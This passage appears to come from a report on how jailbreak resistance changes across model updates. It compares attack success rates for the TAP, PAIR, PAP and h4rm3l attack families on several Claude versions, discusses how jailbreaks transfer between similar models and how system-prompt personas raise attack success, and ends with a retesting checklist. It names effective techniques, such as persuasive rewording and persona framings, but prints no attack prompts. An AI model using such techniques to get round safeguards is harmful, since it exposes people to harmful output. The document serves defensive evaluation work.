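Angell and colleagues later found support for the idea that similarity between models matters. They used StrongREJECT results to compare 380 pairs of open-weight models. For each pair, they measured a jailbreak's strength on one model as its average score over ten replies, then checked whether it succeeded on the other. They also measured how similarly the two models represent text by checking how often the same harmless prompts were close together in both models' internal activations.

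Strong jailbreaks were more likely to transfer between models, and strength predicted transfer more reliably when the models were similar. It never predicted transfer poorly for a highly similar pair. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, so a developer can't assume that an unusual model is safe from attacks that work on other models.

To test whether similarity between models helps jailbreaks transfer, Angell and colleagues trained some models to imitate others' replies to harmless prompts. The models became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better between them, although the imitating model had never seen the other's replies to harmful requests. The researchers concluded that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training.

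These experiments did not compare a model before and after a safety fix, but their results suggest what to expect from an update. If a developer trains an existing model a little further, its representations should change little, and strong jailbreaks should survive unless the training addressed them. If the developer builds a new model from scratch, many old jailbreak prompts may fail by accident, so a drop in their success rate is weak evidence that anyone fixed the underlying weakness.

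### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The most detailed recent comparison is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It covers three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy, cybersecurity and child safety.

Franco used four attack families. TAP and PAIR adapt to the target's replies. PAP rewords each request once to make it persuasive, without feedback from the target, and h4rm3l applies six fixed templates. Franco tested Fable 5.1 with only TAP and PAP, so only those two allow a comparison of all three models.

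A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from five companies then assessed them. A success counted if at least four judges rated the reply harmful. One judge confirmed only 20% of the flagged replies, while the others confirmed 58% to 67%, so most successes needed all four of the other judges to agree.

| Attack success rate per attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
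| TAP (tree search) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP and PAP together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| h4rm3l (fixed templates) | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The fixed templates almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. The other families worked more often, and the newest model was the least resistant to them. The largest change was in persuasive rewording, which succeeded 33 times in 7,826 attempts on Fable 5 and 597 times on Fable 5.1, a difference too large to be due to chance.

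Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, TAP's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but persuasion's success rate on requests about crime and economic harm rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. Opus 4.8 had a different weakness. With TAP and PAP together, 21.9% of attempts to get its help with exploit development succeeded, compared with none on either Fable model.

The choice of judges greatly affected these rates. The first edition of the study, from June 2026, used three judges and required two to agree. It counted 1,188 successes for Opus 4.8 with TAP and PAP, or 7.6% of attempts. The five judges counted 902, or 5.8%, apparently from the same replies. A reader comparing the two editions might think that Opus 4.8 had become safer.

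The ranking of the models was more stable than the rates. Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many of the five votes the rule required. Fable 5.1 had the highest rate when the rule required at least three votes, and Opus 4.8 had the highest when it required one or two.

### What could explain the rise in Fable 5.1

Franco used one open-weight model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later used a newer one to attack Fable 5.1. A better attacker could have raised Fable 5.1's rates even if Fable 5.1 was no weaker than the earlier models.

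Franco argues that this can't be the full explanation because a better attacker should help all attack families about equally. Excluding attempts that got an empty reply, the study describes the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as 16-fold for persuasion (PAP) and "exactly zero" for TAP. But the study's table lists TAP rates of 9.74% and 12.07% with those attempts excluded, so the gap isn't zero. It is also doubtful that a better attacker would help all families equally. TAP can make up for a badly written prompt by trying others, while PAP gets one try, so an attacker that writes better could easily help PAP more.

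Two other results are harder to attribute to the attacker. Child safety successes fell, though a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. The older attacker's persuasive prompts also succeeded seven times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, so that attacker could write effective prompts. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

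The scoring model also changed, though only for TAP. It guides the search and decides which replies the judges see. The judges upheld 93.8% of the replies it flagged for Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest cases, in which case the study missed some successes and Fable 5.1's TAP rate is too low. Franco writes that the judges rejected between a quarter and five-sixths of flagged replies, but the rejection rates calculated from the study's figures range from 6% to 85%. The largest change was in the persuasion tests, which used the same scorer throughout, so the scorer can't explain it.

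Fable 5 also replied less often, returning some text for 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among TAP attempts that did get a reply, the success rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were almost equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%. Franco therefore attributes much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP to its empty replies. For persuasion, excluding empty replies made little difference, with success rates of 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. An empty reply still protects against misuse, whether it comes from the model or a filter. But the study used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones would also go unanswered.

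Finally, the models differ in much more than their fixes. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as a configuration of a new large language model, although its number suggests a small revision. The study doesn't identify which training change made persuasion more effective. It also can't show whether the July 2026 cybersecurity fix lasted. The first edition appeared in June, when Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so Franco almost certainly tested the version without the new classifier.

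The study supports the narrower conclusion that a safety result for one point release (a small update marked with a decimal) is not good evidence about the next, even from the same company a few months later. The direction of the change in persuasion is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. Strictly, the change is a regression only if Anthropic had fixed this weakness in Fable 5, and a low success rate alone doesn't show that it had.

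### Other comparisons across versions

Anthropic's own tests gave similar results. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new model gave harmful replies to 5.33% of harmful requests, up from 3.06% for Fable 5. These were plain requests, not jailbreaks, and Anthropic ran them without its additional safeguards. The company's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate, such as an academic exercise. Persuasive rewording relies on such framings, so the reviewers' finding supports Franco's result without depending on the same attacker or judges.

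The decline does not seem to be a tradeoff for fewer false refusals, which were already rare in Fable 5. In the same tests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and Fable 5.1 refused none.

Protection against cyberattacks apparently held between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while resistance to persuasion on other subjects declined. Anthropic tests this protection with an automated attacker that gets up to 400 calls to a protected model and tries to complete tasks such as deploying ransomware in a test environment. The company had changed the test since its previous report, so it ran the new version on Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and two other older models, and found Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 about equally robust. Franco's results for the two models are also close in this category, at 0.3% and 1.2% for TAP and PAP together.

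Results from a catalog of old jailbreaks are more favorable. The bug bounty program 0DIN runs its known jailbreaks on new models as they appear. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The post doesn't give the size of the catalog, and the government's directive cut short the testing of Fable 5. The results suggest that newer Claude models block many more old prompts, but they don't show whether the techniques behind those prompts still work in new prompts.

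Franco's six fixed templates almost never succeeded on Opus 4.8, but Hall reports that 91 jailbreaks from the catalog worked on it. The templates' failure therefore doesn't mean that known prompts as a whole were obsolete on that model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures how long experts need to find a new jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. Davies gives times of ten minutes and seven hours, apparently for the same comparison. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, because the experts were free to choose their methods, as at scope level 5. But the figure covers only biological misuse, where developers have invested heavily, and AISI's testers still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

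Davies also found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards, so developers have to work on and test safeguards separately.

### System prompts and other settings

A model's resistance to jailbreaks can also change without an update. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models against three published attacks, changing only the system prompt. They used the default setting first, then five system prompts that gave the model different personalities without mentioning safety.

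One personality raised an attack's success rate on a Llama 2 model from 2% to 58% but made almost no difference to the other two attacks on the same model. In another case, a personality lowered a different attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. No personality was consistently safer. Plain harmful requests failed in every setting, so the personalities mattered only in combination with a jailbreak.

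For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality was worse than the default. If the default were just one of six interchangeable settings, another would be worse in about five cases out of six, or 17 or 18 of 21, so the count shows only that the default is rarely the worst case. The size of the shifts is better evidence, and so is a further test with 15 role prompts that users had shared. The default success rate in that test was 14%, and the rates with the role prompts ranged from 10 percentage points lower to 50 higher.

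The models in this study are small and mostly old, so the shifts may be smaller on current ones, but Anthropic's results show that the problem hasn't gone away. With the system prompt of its chat service, Claude.ai, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did almost equally well, giving harmless replies to 99.54% and 99.53% of harmful requests. The decline between versions appeared only in tests without a system prompt, which is how developers may use the models.

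A fix can therefore pass tests in the default setting but fail in a customer's product. It can also seem to have been reversed when the developer has changed only the system prompt.

### What to retest after an update

No single test covers all of these possibilities. The table lists a reasonable minimum.

| Test | What it checks | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prompts: the reported jailbreak and its known variants | Whether an old fix still works | After any change, including to classifiers and system prompts |
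| New prompts from known attack families | Whether old techniques still work | For every new model or classifier |
| Jailbreaks reported for other models | Whether the model shares their weaknesses | For every new model, and when a report arrives |
| The tests above with several common system prompts | Whether the fix holds in customers' products | For every new model |
| Harmless and borderline requests | Whether over-refusal has changed | After any change |
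| Adaptive human testers | How long a new jailbreak takes to find | For major releases |

Retesting saved prompts takes the least effort, but the results are the easiest to misread. A model can block old prompts without becoming much safer, as the GPT-3.5 results show. Searching for new prompts takes more work, but the search can be short. In Franco's study, about half of TAP's successes on both Fable models came at the first step.

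The old and new versions should face the same attacker and scorer, as well as the same requests and judges. If a better attacking model has become available, the tester can run both attackers on both versions to separate the effect of a stronger attack from that of a weaker model. The old version should be tested again, rather than judged by its old results. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous edition, but warns that this isn't evidence of safer models because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

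Outsiders who may lose access to an old version should save its complete replies so that new judges can assess old and new replies together. This would remove the judges as a source of error, but it wouldn't show how the old model would have responded to a new attack.

Comparing only two versions can hide what happened between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, found that three developers' models got worse in a middle version before improving. The researchers saw the decline when they took 50 samples per task but not when they took one. Similarly, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 have nearly the same rate in Franco's TAP results, so comparing only those two would miss both the improvement in Fable 5 and its later loss.

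A retest with only 200 of Franco's requests could catch a big change: persuasion would have succeeded about once on Fable 5 and 15 times on Fable 5.1. A change in one category is much easier to miss. Only about 19 of those 200 requests would have concerned child safety, and TAP would have succeeded on about two of them on Fable 5 and one on Fable 5.1. Detecting a change of that size in either direction would take several hundred child-safety requests.
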